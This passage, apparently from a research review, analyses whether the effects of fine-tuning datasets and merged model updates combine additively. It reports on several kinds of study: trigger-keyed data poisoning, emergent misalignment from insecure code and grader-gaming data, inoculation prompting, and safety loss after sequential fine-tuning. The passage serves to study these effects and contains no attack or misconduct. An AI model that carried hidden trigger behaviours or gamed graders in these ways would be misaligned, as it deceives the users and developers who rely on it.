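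This comes close to the missing control, which would test a single update at the dose used in a merge. If half of either specialist's update lowers the model's score from 68% to below 40%, the drop to 28.8% with half of both can be explained without a harmful interaction between them. Adding the two losses would predict a score of about 8%, which is below chance, so the actual score is, if anything, better than additive.

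Lee and colleagues merged only the MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately. They left the attention layers, which pass information between positions, as they were in the base model. The damage may come from combining new MLP layers with old attention layers, which would be an interaction between two parts of one update and, again, not between specialists.

The size of the updates alone correctly separated all 22 merges into destructive and harmless. The smallest value for a destructive merge was 21 times the largest for a harmless one. Lee and colleagues also varied the size experimentally by further training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion words or word fragments each, the merge was harmless. After another billion at five times the learning rate, both models were better at their own subject,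 but the merged model scored 35.8%, compared with 56.1% for the base model. This is evidence that the extra training contributed to the damage, although it increased the disagreement between the updates as well as their size.

The repair method, PRISM, works mainly by making the update small. It removes all but the largest changes from the average update and shrinks the rest, leaving 2.2% of the original length. The mathematics and coding merge then scored 67.8%, while multiplying the whole average update by 0.022 gave 68.1%, and both are practically the base model's score. On a harder mathematics test, the repaired model scored 30.2%, compared with 38.2% for the base model and 53.6% for the specialist, so the repair prevented the collapse but did not preserve the mathematical ability.

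### Why the predictors disagree

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from the different ranges of update lengths they examined. Rahamim and colleagues' factual adapters all came from the same short training procedure and had similar lengths, so length could predict little. Lee and colleagues compared similarly modest fine-tuning with specialist models that had moved much further from the base, and found that length was a strong predictor. The Lots-of-LoRAs adapters fall in between. Their lengths varied little except in the group that survived least often, which had an average length of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 in the other groups.

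The gradient result may have a similar explanation. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned with a penalty that favoured smaller steps, accuracy after merging rose by 0.41 points on average. They attribute this to better-aligned gradients, but smaller updates should interact less anyway.

The studies also predict different outcomes. An update can lose its skill if its dose is too small, and a merge can ruin the base model if the doses are too large. What the base model already knows matters for the first problem, and the size of the updates matters for the second. A developer who lowers every dose to avoid ruining the base model therefore makes it more likely that some of the specialists' skills will be lost.

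## Do the effects of training datasets add up when a model is trained on several?

Each combination of datasets needs its own training run, so few researchers have trained enough combinations to test whether the effects of datasets add up. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) did 751 fine-tuning runs to measure how training on one kind of task affects another.

### Eight kinds of task from one set of papers

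The tasks come from 110 scientific papers on how the brain controls movement. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned passages from these papers into eight kinds of task: definitions, fill-in-the-blank questions, term matching, two forms of multiple choice, causal explanations, critiques of methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence. Because they all come from the same papers, the tasks differ mainly in what the model has to do and much less in subject.

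In the main experiment, each run fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples, divided equally among one to six kinds of task. Siboni and Rostami then tested the model on kinds it had not trained on. In genetic terms, the mutations are the kinds of task in the training mix, and the phenotype is accuracy on a kind left out of it. They fitted an additive model, with one fixed effect for each kind, and used it to predict each mixture from all the others. They did this for two models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B, and again for Qwen3-32B with tasks made from abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. The table gives the share of variance explained, with the average error in percentage points in brackets:

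| Prediction based on | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B, cancer abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds in the mixture | 0.114 (4.66) | 0.003 (3.92) | 0.153 (2.52) |
| One effect per kind | 0.768 (2.44) | 0.746 (1.82) | 0.557 (1.95) |
| One effect per kind and all 21 pairwise terms | 0.840 (1.73) | 0.849 (1.34) | 0.522 (1.95) |

These figures are for mixtures left out of the fit, where a model that had only fitted noise would explain nothing. They therefore need no correction for random scores, unlike the additive share of a complete landscape. Adding pairwise terms reduces the average error by more than a quarter in the first two conditions, which is good evidence that some kinds of task interact.

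In the third condition they don't help, probably because of noise. The cancer test has about 180 questions for each kind of task, so an accuracy of 33% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, while mixtures differed from their average by only 2.8 points.

Some of the apparent interactions may also come from the measurement scale. Siboni and Rostami fitted accuracy rather than log-odds, and counted an open-ended answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.85.

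### Why "A helps B while B hurts A" is not epistasis

On Qwen3-32B, adding definitions to the training mix in place of an average kind of task raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, while adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The effect of one task on the other differed significantly from the reverse effect in 14 of the 28 task pairs on Qwen3-32B and in 13 on Mistral-24B. In three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral-24B, one effect was significantly helpful and the reverse effect significantly harmful.

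The two numbers describe different traits. One is the effect of definitions data on multi-hop accuracy, and the other is the effect of multi-hop data on definition accuracy. Each is the effect of a single update on a single trait, so the pattern is pleiotropy rather than an interaction between the two tasks. Epistasis between the two datasets would mean, for example, that together they change accuracy on causal explanations by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. That difference is the same whichever dataset comes first. An additive model can still have any pattern of helpful and harmful effects across traits, and Siboni and Rostami estimated all of these effects with an additive model.

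The asymmetry matters because developers often choose training data by its similarity to the target task, which is the same in both directions. On multi-hop questions and critiques, mixtures chosen by similarity scored 3 to 10 points lower than mixtures of the same size chosen by measured effects.

The study always left the target task out of the training mix, so it doesn't show how other datasets interact with a task's own training data, which is the usual worry about interference.

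### What a fixed budget hides

When the total number of examples is fixed, adding a dataset leaves fewer examples of the others, which can look like epistasis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 20%, that 6,000 examples of A raise the score to 30%, that 6,000 examples of B raise it to 26%, and that the gains are proportional to the number of examples. A mixture with 3,000 of each then scores 28%, so the epistasis is 28 − 30 − 26 + 20 = −8 points. B's effect appears to change sign, since B raises the base model's score but lowers the score of a model with A from 30% to 28%, even though each example of B adds the same amount in both cases. With 6,000 examples of each, the mixture would score 36% and the epistasis would be zero.

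Longer runs avoid the displacement, but the diminishing returns from extra training can look like negative epistasis. Experimenters therefore have to vary the number of examples from each dataset independently.

A negative effect in a fixed-budget study may therefore only mean that a dataset is less useful than the examples it displaced. The critiques are an exception. Qwen3-32B answered 20% of multi-hop questions correctly before fine-tuning, and 32.1% after training on the six kinds of task other than critiques and multi-hop questions. When critiques were added as a seventh kind, accuracy was 22.0%. Adding them removed a seventh of the examples of each other kind, which would lower accuracy by less than 2 points if the gain were proportional to the number of examples. Accuracy fell by 10 points, so the critiques themselves must have lowered it. The additive model, which was fitted without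 the seven-kind mixture, gives the critiques an effect of −9.9 points, almost exactly the observed fall.

Siboni and Rostami also prove that no data can separate a benefit of having more datasets from the average effect of the datasets. Suppose three datasets have effects of +5, +2 and −1. Their effects could instead be +3, 0 and −3, with each dataset also adding 2 points by making the mixture more varied. In both cases, the first two datasets together add 7 points and all three add 6, and the totals also match for every other mixture. So if accuracy rises with the number of tasks, this shows only that the average task helps, which doesn't justify adding every task available.

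In their data, the slope of accuracy against the number of kinds correlated at 0.90 with the average effect. This is hardly independent evidence, because the slope is by definition a weighted average of the effects.

The same problem affects interactions. Every mixture of n datasets contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so an average pairwise interaction cannot be distinguished from a general curve in the number of datasets. Averaged merges had this problem too, since dilution and interaction both fitted their accuracy curve. Mixtures of this kind can show that some pairs interact more than others, but not whether the average interaction is positive or negative after accounting for dilution.

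### Predictions recorded in advance

For each target, Siboni and Rostami kept only the kinds of task with a positive effect and predicted how much training on these would improve on training with all seven. They recorded the predictions before the test runs. Over eight comparisons, the average error was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change. On Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 22% to 34% on multi-hop questions and from 8% to 16% on critiques.

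This result supports the additive model but is a weak test of whether interactions matter. For multi-hop questions and critiques, at least three quarters of the predicted gain came from dropping the single most harmful kind of task. Adding pairwise terms when choosing mixtures didn't help consistently. In a retrospective comparison, it increased the gain from 5.0 to 5.4 points on Qwen3-32B but reduced it from 5.8 to 4.9 on Mistral-24B.

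The single effects carry over well between models. Those for Qwen3-32B correlated at 0.88 with those for Mistral-24B, and at 0.76 to 0.92 with those for four smaller Qwen3 models. Mixtures chosen using the largest model beat the seven-kind mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons on the smaller ones. A developer might therefore be able to measure effects on a small model, with less compute. The effects for the cancer abstracts correlated much less with the others (0.28 to 0.55), although noise would lower these correlations.

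The chosen mixtures also had side effects. On tasks other than the target, they scored on average 2.4 points lower than the seven-kind mixture.

The additive model failed to predict the effect of training order. In a separate experiment, Siboni and Rostami trained models on two kinds of task in consecutive blocks, expecting better results when the more helpful kind came last. This prediction held for only one of five pairs, definitions and critiques. On Qwen3-4B, putting definitions last raised multi-hop accuracy by 9.6 points compared with the reverse order. In another pair, the order predicted to be better was 5.5 points worse. Both orders used the same examples, so a developer who trains in stages can't rely on effects measured in shuffled mixtures.

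### Interactions between single examples

Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, apply the epistasis formula to individual training examples. They fine-tune a model on one, two or three examples and measure the fractional drop in its loss on other data. They then calculate reference-based terms, using the untrained base model as the reference. On about 100 triplets of examples, single effects and pairwise interactions explained 90% of the variance. Including the interactions reduced the average error from 0.014 to 0.004.

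For a triplet, the error that remains after including all the pairs is the third-order term, so 0.004 is the average size of that term, including noise. Zhang and colleagues say the remaining errors are smaller than the variation between training seeds, but they don't give a figure for that variation. Each third-order term combines seven measured scores, so independent noise of only about 0.002 in each score would produce an average error of 0.004 even with no third-order interaction. Zhang and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the triplets, so the 90% may not apply to randomly chosen ones.

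They report redundancy within domains, such as mathematics or code, and complementarity between them. The evidence for complementarity is modest. In a pilot with 40 examples from four domains, 38 of 60 cross-domain pairs reduced the loss of Qwen3-8B by more than the sum of their separate effects. If positive and negative interactions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, but that figure assumes the pairs are independent, and they share examples. No pair showed complementarity on Pythia-1B or Qwen3-1.7B, so the pattern depends on the model.

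In larger sets, redundancy clearly dominates. Random sets of five examples from the pilot reduced the loss by 14%, and random sets of 20 reduced it by 33%. If the effects added up, 20 examples would have reduced it by 57%. Part of the shortfall comes from the scale, since no set can remove more than 100% of the loss. But if every five examples removed the same fraction of the remaining loss, 20 would still remove 46%. A pairwise model that works for triplets may therefore work much worse for a realistic dataset.

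Zhang and colleagues also propose an algorithm that first decides how many examples to take from each domain. Training on 1,000 examples it chose from 50,000 reduced the loss by 69.4%, compared with 66.6% for equal numbers from each domain. With 500 examples, it did worse than equal numbers. The algorithm predicts a set's value from its domain counts and the average value and spread of its examples. It doesn't use the measured interactions between pairs, so its success is weak evidence about them. Training on all 50,000 examples reduced the loss by only 54.8%, although their theory assumes that more data never hurts.

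### Estimating interactions without retraining

Measuring interactions by retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers try to calculate them instead. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a training example were removed or added. The standard method estimates the resulting shift in the weights, multiplies it by the slope of a chosen score, and adds up the results for a group of examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second-order term. If two examples shift the weights by a and b, their interaction is approximately aᵀHb, where H is the Hessian of the score. This is the same expression as the approximate epistasis between two small task vectors.

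Heo and colleagues show that, in simple classifiers, two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complement each other if their labels differ. A pair with different labels helps the model find the boundary between the classes.

An earlier method by Basu and colleagues corrects instead for the second-order change in the weights, the other source of epistasis in retraining. When Heo and colleagues added this correction to their own, the estimates either changed little or got substantially worse. This is probably because the correction is hard to estimate, and it doesn't show that the effect is small.

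Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six small problems. The rank correlation between the two was up to 0.67 higher than with the additive method. They deliberately tested groups of similar examples, where additive estimates are known to fail.

They also used the method to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9% with the second-order term, 57.3% with the additive method and 63.0% with random examples. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the additive method scored 19% and random examples scored 47%. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores tends to produce many near-duplicates, whose benefits don't add up. So interactions can matter a lot when an additive forecast is used to search for the best mixture, even if they account for little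 of the variance among ordinary mixtures.

Some of the improvement may come from aᵀHa, the part of the second-order term that gives the curvature along each example's own shift, rather than from interactions between examples. This part penalises examples that move the weights a long way. Comparing the full correction with this part alone would show how much the interactions contribute.

### Merged models as stand-ins for retrained ones

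A developer who already has a model fine-tuned on each dataset could also merge those models to forecast the result of joint training. Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Merge to Mix*. For each of eight image tasks, they trained CLIP on each of the 127 combinations of the other seven tasks' datasets. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of the 63 combinations of six language datasets and tested the resulting models on nine skills, mostly in Japanese. They then compared each trained model with a plain average of the corresponding single-dataset models.

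Within each task, the accuracies of merged and retrained models had an average correlation of 0.78 for images and 0.57 for language. This doesn't show that merging reproduces the interactions, because if one dataset helps and another hurts under both methods, the scores will correlate even if the epistasis is completely different. A better test would subtract the best additive fit from each set of scores and correlate the remainders. This is possible because the runs and the base model together form complete fitness landscapes, which could also be used to count peaks and calculate exact interaction terms at every order.

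Tao and colleagues used the merged models to choose a mixture for each task, then trained on it. Average accuracy on the image tasks was 52.4%, compared with 48.2% for training on all seven datasets. For language, the averages were 48.9% and 40.3%. But for six of the nine language skills, the merged and retrained models have exactly the same score, probably because the chosen "mixture" was a single dataset, which would make them the same model. The language result therefore mainly shows that one suitable dataset can beat a mixture of six.

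On the image tasks, the merged models averaged 58.7%, compared with 52.4% for the models retrained on the same mixtures. Tao and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible explanation is that averaging shrinks the updates from fine-tuning, which should do less damage on the four tasks (of eight) where every fine-tuned model did worse than the original CLIP. If so, merged models can help rank mixtures by their side effects but will tend to understate the size of those effects.

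Siboni and Rostami describe another complete set of runs, by Jung and Jung (2026), who trained on every subset of five instruction tasks at four budgets and tested on the same five tasks. The best number of tasks grew with the budget. Siboni and Rostami point out that this could simply mean that the average task becomes more helpful as the budget grows. An advantage of the design is that each target is sometimes in the training mix, so it could show how other tasks interact with the target's own data.

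### Affinities without joint training

Large collections have too many combinations of datasets to train a model on each one. In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) work with 309 tasks, which form 47,586 pairs. They fine-tune one model per task and measure how well it predicts the answers for each other task, compared with the model trained on that other task. Averaging the two directions gives an affinity for each pair. In their graphical model, the tasks are points and the affinities are the strengths of the links between them. They choose the mixture by rewarding weight on tasks with strong links to the whole collection and penalising weight on pairs of strongly linked tasks, which they treat as redundant.

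The penalty has the form of a pairwise interaction, but none of the models used to compute it were trained on two tasks. It assumes that tasks whose models make similar predictions are redundant when trained together. Averaging the two directions also discards the asymmetry that Siboni and Rostami found. Without a further correction that favours spreading the weight across tasks, the best mixture consists of a single task. Chanda and colleagues report better benchmark results than with simple mixing rules, but the improvement could come from a sensible spread of tasks even if the affinities don't match real interactions. Training jointly on a sample of high- and low-affinity pairs would test the assumption. If it holds, affinities could be a way to choose which pairs to measure using little compute.

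### Capability scores and rare behaviours

In studies that trained models on combinations of datasets and fitted the results, the datasets' individual effects explain most of the variation, and adding pairwise terms usually improves the forecast. But these studies measured accuracy or average loss, and neither is a good guide to rare unwanted behaviours. If two datasets together made a model deceive users in one conversation out of a hundred, its average loss on ordinary text would hardly change. The remaining errors are also large relative to the rates of such behaviours. Siboni and Rostami's lowest average error on Qwen3-32B was 1.7 points, which is small for an accuracy of 30% but would make a forecast that a model will deceive users in 1% of conversations almost useless.

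Effects on rare behaviours may also combine differently. The accuracies in these experiments mostly change by a few points in the middle of the scale, where effects that are additive in log-odds look nearly additive in accuracy too. Near 0%, as in the earlier examples of harmful answers, effects that are additive in log-odds can produce a large apparent interaction in the rate.

Much of the expensive work for a direct test is already done. If Tao and colleagues still have their 63 language models, someone could ask each of them, and the base model, a few thousand questions designed to elicit lies. This would give a complete landscape for dishonesty without further training.

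## Can one part of the training switch on or reverse the side effect of another?

The effects of different datasets on accuracy are mostly additive. Experiments on other behaviours have found much stronger interactions, including datasets that have no effect separately but a large effect together.

### Clean data that activates poisoned data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. The poisoned examples were associated with a trait, such as answering in German, and all contained a trigger, such as the user name Michael. The clean examples were the same kind of task without the trait or the trigger. The title refers to the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

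In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B continued number sequences for a user named Michael under an instruction to answer only in German. Clarke and colleagues kept only plain lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise.

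A model can pick up a trait from apparently unrelated data if a model with the same base wrote that data, which researchers call subliminal learning. The other three settings don't depend on this:

- **Bird names.** The poisoned answers are bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use, and the clean answers are names from the same book that still are. The trait is answering as if in the nineteenth century.
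- **Gaming the grader.** The poisoned answers exploit the stated grading criterion, under a system prompt that asks for this. The clean answers are the model's own, under a normal assistant prompt. The trait is broad misalignment.
- **Images.** The poisoned examples are handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. The clean examples are the same digits without that patch, correctly labelled. The trait is classifying other patched digits (5, 6, 8 and 9) as 7.

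| Trait, measured with the trigger | Untrained model | Clean data only | Poisoned data only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German answers | – | 0% | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | – | at most 4.9% | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images classified as 7 | – | – | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment experiment has all four conditions. For the first two traits, the clean-only rates come from training sets smaller than the mixtures. The image experiment compares the poisoned data alone with the mixture.

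The controls rule out longer training and more poisoned data as explanations. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced a German rate of at most 4.0%. Removing the names from every example brought the rate to 0% in all nine settings tested, as did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions. In the image experiment, adding correctly labelled digits of the other classes lowered the error slightly, to 6.2%. So the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data and lack the trigger.

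The exact effect sizes are less certain. With 30% poisoned examples in a set of 30,000, the German rate averaged 58.7% in one group of runs and 36.7% in another. The judge of the nineteenth-century persona was also lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent one.

### What kind of epistasis is it?

The untrained model answers English questions in English, so its German rate is practically zero. The epistasis is then

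e = 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +72 percentage points

The poisoned data and the clean data each add nothing alone, but either one adds 72 points when the other is present. Neither effect changes direction, so this is very strong positive magnitude epistasis, not sign epistasis.

Three of the four rates are zero, so the apparent interaction could come from the measuring scale. Zero German answers out of 150 means a true rate below about 2%. For the effects to add up in log-odds, each dataset alone would have to raise the log-odds of a German answer by at least 4.8. It is hard to see why number lists written for other users, without the German instruction, would do that.

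Measurements inside the model also suggest a real interaction. Clarke and colleagues recorded how the German instruction changes the original model's internal activity, then measured how far training shifts the activity in that direction. With Michael in the prompt, the shift was 100 units in a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists and 600 in the model trained on the mixture. They did not report this measurement for a model trained only on clean data.

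For misalignment, the interaction e is 15.7 − 6.7 − 5.4 + 4.3 = +7.9 points. It remains on the log-odds scale, where adding the separate effects would give the mixture a rate of 8.4% instead of the observed 15.7%. A fixed budget can't explain the interaction either, because the mixture contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the poisoned set.

The interaction also depends on the prompt. Geneticists would call the presence or absence of Michael's name a difference in environment, like testing bacteria with and without a drug. The epistasis is +72 points in one environment and zero in the other, so an experiment that never used the name would miss the interaction. In the image experiment, the same clean data had opposite effects on different tests. When trained without the clean data, the classifier labelled 83.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even when they had no patch. Adding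 the clean data removed that error but raised the error on the other patched digits.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the interaction with ridge regression, which fits a straight-line model while penalising large coefficients. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait. Let t be the share of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and m the share it attributes to Michael. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the regression chooses t and m to minimise

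P(1 − t − m)² + Ct² + 50t² + 1,500m²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which have the task, the name and the full trait. The second is the error on the clean examples, which have the task but no trait. The last two are the penalties, with illustrative constants of 50 and 1,500. The penalty on the name is larger because a name is a weaker feature than a whole task.

| Training data | t (task) | m (Michael) |
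| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 poisoned | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 0.01 | 0.76 |

With only poisoned data, the penalty is smallest when the regression attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. Adding clean data increases the error of that attribution, because it would predict German where there is none. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the number task, so the model shows only the share m. Clean data alone gives m = 0, and the predicted epistasis is 0.76 − 0.03 = +0.73. The two datasets interact even though the regression has no interaction term between task and name, because together they determine its coefficients.

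The model predicts the direction of the effect and which pairs of datasets might interact. It also implies that unrelated clean data does nothing, as in the German experiment, and that mixtures have the largest effect when the size of the training set is fixed. But it does not predict the size of the interaction in advance. The full version includes a number q, from 0 to 1, for how closely the clean data matches the poisoned data, and q has to be estimated from the same experiment it is supposed to predict. If the penalty on the task is small, the effect should peak when the poisoned fraction is √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% for a perfect match. The German rate peaked at 30% to 35%, which would imply a q of about 0.2 to 0.3. The bird-name results peaked at 15% or less, which would imply a q of at most 0.03, even though both kinds of example are requests for the name of a bird.

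The model also implies that poisoned data alone never transmits much of the trait, but large enough poisoned sets did so in another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it. It also leaves out the optimiser, although the German effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. They call the model a simplified hypothesis, which seems right. It is still useful in practice because it suggests that checks of a dataset for side effects should include testing it mixed with ordinary examples of the same task, using prompts that share features with the dataset.

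### Data that suppresses a side effect

Adding benign data can also hide a side effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure-code dataset with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, compared with 20% for insecure code alone. Since benign data alone has practically no effect on this rate, the epistasis is about −20 percentage points.

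The suppression depended on the prompt. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time, and the model trained on 20% insecure code did so 22.3% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. These experiments cover all four conditions and show why the choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of updates.

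Dubiński and colleagues also retested one of the original controls, in which users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned teaching and a legitimate purpose. This partly supports the *Nature* referee who suspected that the innocent request was hiding the generalisation. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

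Inoculation prompting suppresses a trait by asking for it during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English without that instruction, though still often in capitals. The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on flawed code, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the flaw had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's behaviour in general.

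In genetic terms, an inoculated dataset is a different version of one mutation, so comparing it with the original dataset doesn't test for epistasis between two updates. One inoculation experiment comes closer. A Qwen model first learned to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on such an association worked after this first stage but not before it, so the earlier training switched on the prompt's protective effect. This comparison covers two of the four conditions, the inoculated data with and without the first stage.

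Inoculation can also leave a side effect that a trigger switches on. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which made 54.0% of its answers misaligned. When they added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, the rate was 11.3% in tests without the prompt and 53.4% in tests with it. The model's rate before fine-tuning was 4.8%. At a higher learning rate, the prompt gave no clear protection.

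Developers can partly predict how well inoculation will work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. A developer can therefore compare many prompts without training a model on each one. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit emergent misalignment often fail to do so in the model before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

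Two traits are entangled when the presence of one changes the probability of the other. In a small proof of concept from 2026, an experimenter trained a Qwen model's weights so that it would behave normally even with a harmful adapter attached. After five rounds, a new adapter trained on bad medical advice made 11% of the model's answers on other subjects misaligned, compared with 26% before. The rate of bad medical advice fell only from 56% to 46%. With adapters trained on bad financial advice, misalignment on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 26%, while the rate of bad financial advice stayed at about 90%. The protective training therefore seems to have weakened the entanglement between bad advice and misalignment on other subjects more than it reduced the bad advice itself. If the model is almost never misaligned without an adapter, both before and after the protective training, the epistasis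 for the medical adapter is about −15 points.

### Reversals

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a clear case of sign epistasis when they pretrained a language model with one billion parameters, with and without text from the anonymous forum 4chan. They then applied fine-tuning that included DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. All four conditions are available, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100:

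| Toxicity score | Before DPO | After DPO | Effect of DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean pretraining data | 41.40 | 38.86 | −2.54 |
| With 10% toxic data | 49.50 | 27.45 | −22.05 |
| Effect of toxic data | +8.10 | −11.41 | e = −19.51 |

The toxic data made the model more toxic before DPO and less toxic after it. On a second benchmark, the effect of the toxic data changed from +14.9 to −16.7. Both models were trained on the same amount of clean text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can remove it more precisely. They pretrained each version of this small model only twice, and the toxic data was part of pretraining rather than a fine-tuning update. Later training doesn't always reverse the effects of pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained on positive discussion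 of AI remained more aligned than others after identical later training.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found another reversal while testing two safeguards. They fine-tuned chat models on three harmless tasks in sequence, which made the models comply with more harmful requests. The first safeguard, exposure, trains on examples of suitable refusals and helpful answers. The second, distillation, uses the same examples but trains the model to keep the original model's output probabilities. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with:

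| Model | Neither | Distillation only | Exposure only | Both | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 69.6% | 46.7% | 1.0% | 7.1% | +29.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | +33.6 |

Most of this interaction arises because a rate can't fall below zero. For Mistral, adding the two effects would give −21.9%. The effect of distillation on Mistral also reverses: it lowers the rate by 22.9 points on its own but raises it by 6.1 points when exposure is present. The original Mistral complied with 52.1% of the requests, and distillation moves the model back towards that behaviour, so it lowers a rate of 69.6% and raises a rate of 1.0%. A developer could have predicted the direction of each change. For Llama, the change from 1.2% to 1.4% is too small to count as a reversal.

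### The order of training

The same study trained both models without safeguards on writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions, in all six possible orders. Depending on the order, the rate of harmful compliance rose from 52.1% to between 57.9% and 76.2% for Mistral, and from 5.8% to between 19.6% and 52.1% for Llama.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the models after every stage, so all four conditions are available for each pair of tasks, in both orders. Additive forecasts calculated from the single tasks compare with the measured rates as follows:

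| First two stages | Llama, forecast | Llama, measured | Mistral, forecast | Mistral, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, then science | 35.0% | 34.6% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| Science, then code | 35.0% | 22.1% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Code, then summaries | 53.3% | 30.4% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Summaries, then code | 53.3% | 30.4% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Science, then summaries | 33.3% | 22.1% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
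| Summaries, then science | 33.3% | 38.8% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The test has only 240 requests, so differences of less than about 10 points could be noise. The forecasts are most clearly wrong for Llama, where four of the six are 11 to 23 points too high. The effects of training on code and science are nearly additive in one order but not in the other.

The effect of training on code reversed depending on when it came in the sequence. It raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when it came first, but lowered it from 38.8% to 24.6% when it came last, after summaries and science. Mistral showed the same pattern. This may be because each stage partly overwrites the effects of earlier ones.

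Training on science questions is a weaker example than it first appears. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that Llama's rate was 10.4% when science came first and averaged 47.7% when it came last, but the higher figure includes the damage from the two earlier tasks. The science stage itself added 4.6 percentage points when it came first and 12.9 or 21.7 when it came last, depending on the order of the earlier tasks. In log-odds, these increases are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, so most of the difference comes from measuring in percentage points.

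The order of training still matters with a method designed to keep two objectives apart. With the method proposed in *OrthAlign* (2025), the harmless rate was 88.1% when harmlessness training came before helpfulness training and 92.7% when it came after. Helpfulness was also higher when its training came last. These comparisons don't include training for either objective alone with the same method.

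*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a more stable effect. Models stayed safer after later fine-tuning if their original safety data was less similar to the new data, and this held with either of two defences added later. The paper calls the original data's contribution additive because the effect kept the same direction, but its size could still have depended on the defence, which would be magnitude epistasis.

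### Safety after merging

Song and Zheng note in their survey that a merged model can behave unsafely in ways that none of its source models did. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), by contrast, merged a model trained to refuse all requests with one trained for classification. The merged model kept refusing but lost most of the classification ability. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, but the refusal vector was four to five times as large in each layer. This difference in size could explain the result without epistasis. The missing comparison is a test of each vector alone at the dose used in the merge.

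Merging a chat model back towards its own base is simpler, because only the strength of one update changes. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma and Qwen models. The merged models became less safe on a test of toxic language, with scores approaching those of the base models, while their scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The loss of safety therefore comes from weakening the update.

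## Can measured interactions forecast side effects better than other methods?

To measure interactions, a developer has to build and test many models. Researchers have also forecast side effects from the training data, from a model's internal activity and from short trial runs. They have tested these forecasts on different problems from the interaction models, so there is no direct comparison yet. The published results still provide a baseline that an interaction model would have to beat.

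### Reading the training data

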